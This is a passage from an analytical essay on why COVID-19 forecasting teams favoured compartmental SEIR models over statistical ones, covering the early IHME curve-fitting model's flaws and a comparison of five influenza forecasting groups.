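Forecasters from outside epidemiology included Jurgen Doornik, Jennifer Castle and David Hendry at Oxford, who published short-term forecasts from 2020 onwards. They divided the series into overlapping windows, fitted trends to the logarithm of the counts in each window and averaged the results, so the forecast could adapt quickly when growth changed. They reported that their method could outperform several epidemiological models early in the pandemic, but presented it as a complement to those models because it couldn't evaluate policies.

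McDonald and colleagues' autoregression and Coroneo and colleagues' quadratic curve forecast well at short range, so more statistical models like these might have improved the Hub's forecasts one or two weeks ahead.

Anyone could submit forecasts to the Hub, so exclusion can't explain why few teams used statistical models. More teams from outside epidemiology would not necessarily have meant more statistical models either. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco entered a regression derived from SEIR equations. UMass-MechBayes, a compartmental model, came from a university group that, according to Reich, specializes in statistical models.

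The workload may have discouraged people from contributing, since teams had to submit a new file every week, often on top of other jobs. Taylor and Taylor describe frequent "entry and exit" of teams, which is consistent with many struggling to keep going. But nobody seems to have measured how many potential contributors stayed away for this reason, or which types of model they would have used.

The work of producing a forecast every week should also have favoured simple statistical models. Once someone has written an autoregression, a computer can download the data and produce the forecast in minutes, whereas UMass-MechBayes needed weekly checks by hand. If lack of time had been the main constraint, teams should have abandoned elaborate compartmental models first.

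Experience with forecasting may have mattered more than academic discipline. In the 2015–16 influenza challenge, seven models came from teams that had taken part the year before and seven from newcomers, and the returning teams' forecasts were significantly more accurate. Regular forecasters learn how useful a simple benchmark is. A newcomer in April 2020 might not have known that an autoregression would be competitive, since most of the evidence came later. This is conjecture too, but it would help explain why experienced influenza groups were more willing to use autoregressions.

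### The early IHME model

For a few weeks in spring 2020, the best-known COVID-19 model in the United States was statistical. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) released it on 25 March, and the White House and the CDC used its forecasts.

IHME avoided SEIR equations because, its researchers argued, the usual assumption of random mixing ignored distancing and led to predictions of millions of American deaths. They pointed to Wuhan, where strict distancing began on 23 January. By mid-March the city was reporting one new infection a day or fewer, and less than 0.5% of its people had been infected, while SIR models generally suggested 25% to 70%. The researchers modelled deaths because death counts seemed more reliable than case counts, which depended on scarce tests.

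The bell-shaped curve of daily deaths was a problem after the peak because it is symmetric. If deaths rise from 40 to 2,000 a day in four weeks, the curve brings them back to 40 in the next four. It cannot represent a long plateau or a second wave. According to the Cleveland Fed economists, the March forecast did poorly at longer horizons, possibly for this reason.

The model's uncertainty intervals were also too narrow, because IHME fitted the curve to cumulative deaths as though the error on each day were independent. A cumulative total includes every earlier day, so if a state wrongly adds 50 deaths on Monday, the totals for Tuesday and Wednesday are also 50 too high. Counting these as three separate errors makes the data look more informative than they are. The Texas group noticed the mistake and fitted daily deaths instead.

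Critics attacked IHME's curve-fitting approach as well as its forecasts. The reinsurer RGA's *COVID-19 Brief* calls the model's lack of a mechanism both its advertised "feature" and its widely criticized "bug". According to Sudhakar and colleagues, IHME used curve-fitting alone only until 29 April, then combined a fitted curve with an SEIR model.

The Cleveland Fed economists note that IHME's projections from May and June matched deaths into mid-July. They credit the extra data, which would have allowed more precise estimates of the original curve's parameters. But IHME had already added SEIR equations when it made those projections, so the improvement may have come from the new model.

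The IHME episode could have put other teams off statistical models. Rahmandad and colleagues report in their appendix that the teams that changed method mostly moved from curve-fitting to compartmental models, as one would expect if curve-fitting had gained a bad reputation. But no team is known to have named IHME as its reason, and these teams may have switched because their own curves failed when deaths didn't fall as fast as they had risen.

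There is also evidence against the view that IHME's early failures discouraged other teams from using statistical models. IHME's model inspired at least one other statistical forecast, the Texas group's regression, which was an attempt to fix it. Ohio State's March forecasts, which used transmission equations, were no better than IHME's at long range, and both models missed the second rise in the summer. If early failures had been enough to discredit a method, they should have discredited structural models too.

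Any stigma from IHME's errors also came too late to explain why teams initially preferred compartmental models. Teams were already running or building many of the Hub's SEIR models in April. Non-compartmental models then became more common in the following months, when IHME's errors were well known.

### Which explanations fit best

The five influenza groups in Reich and colleagues' comparison provide a small natural experiment, because all five universities or laboratories also entered the COVID-19 Hub:

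| Institution | Method for influenza | Early COVID-19 model |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia University | Mostly compartmental | CU-select: compartmental |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Statistical | CMU-TimeSeries: autoregression |
| University of Texas at Austin | Statistical (search for similar past weeks) | UT-Mobility: regression with phone data |
| University of Massachusetts Amherst | Statistical | UMass-MechBayes: compartmental |
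| Los Alamos National Laboratory | SIR model with a statistical correction | LANL-GrowthRate: mainly regression |

Three of the five groups kept the type of model they knew, which is what we would expect if habit decides the method. If the shortage of data decides it, statistical groups should switch to compartmental models, but only one of three did, and Los Alamos switched from a compartmental model to a statistical one. Habit explains these cases better, though five cases can't settle much and groups from the same institution don't always include the same people.

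Only two of these five entries were fully compartmental, so most of the Hub's compartmental models came from other teams. Many of those teams had never taken part in a forecasting challenge, and the SIR model was the obvious place for them to start.

Up to March 2021, most of the switches that Rahmandad and colleagues recorded were from statistical to compartmental models. This is also evidence against a lack of data being the only reason few teams used statistical models, because some compartmental teams should then have switched to them as more data arrived. The statistical share must have grown mainly because new teams joined and others left. Once a team had a working SEIR model, it had little reason to build a different kind, particularly if an official was also using the model to compare policies.

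The evidence best supports a combination of three of the explanations. Teams were familiar with the SIR model, they could build medical knowledge into it when there were few counts to learn from, and they could use it to answer questions about interventions that a plain autoregression couldn't. The shortage of data probably mattered most in the first two or three months, and habit and policy work after that. The separate effects of habit and policy work are much harder to estimate, because either would lead a team to keep its SEIR model.

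Recruitment plausibly explains why other types of model became more common later, but there is little sign that the Hub kept statisticians out or that weekly deadlines deterred them more than anyone else. IHME's failure probably had a small effect at most. The effect of the public fascination with R0 is the hardest to assess, because it would have come through the popularity of the SIR model and can't be measured separately.

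The Hub's files don't show whether a team first tested a simple autoregression and rejected it or never considered one, which are very different choices. A short questionnaire could still provide this information if it covered that choice, along with when each team built its model and for whom.
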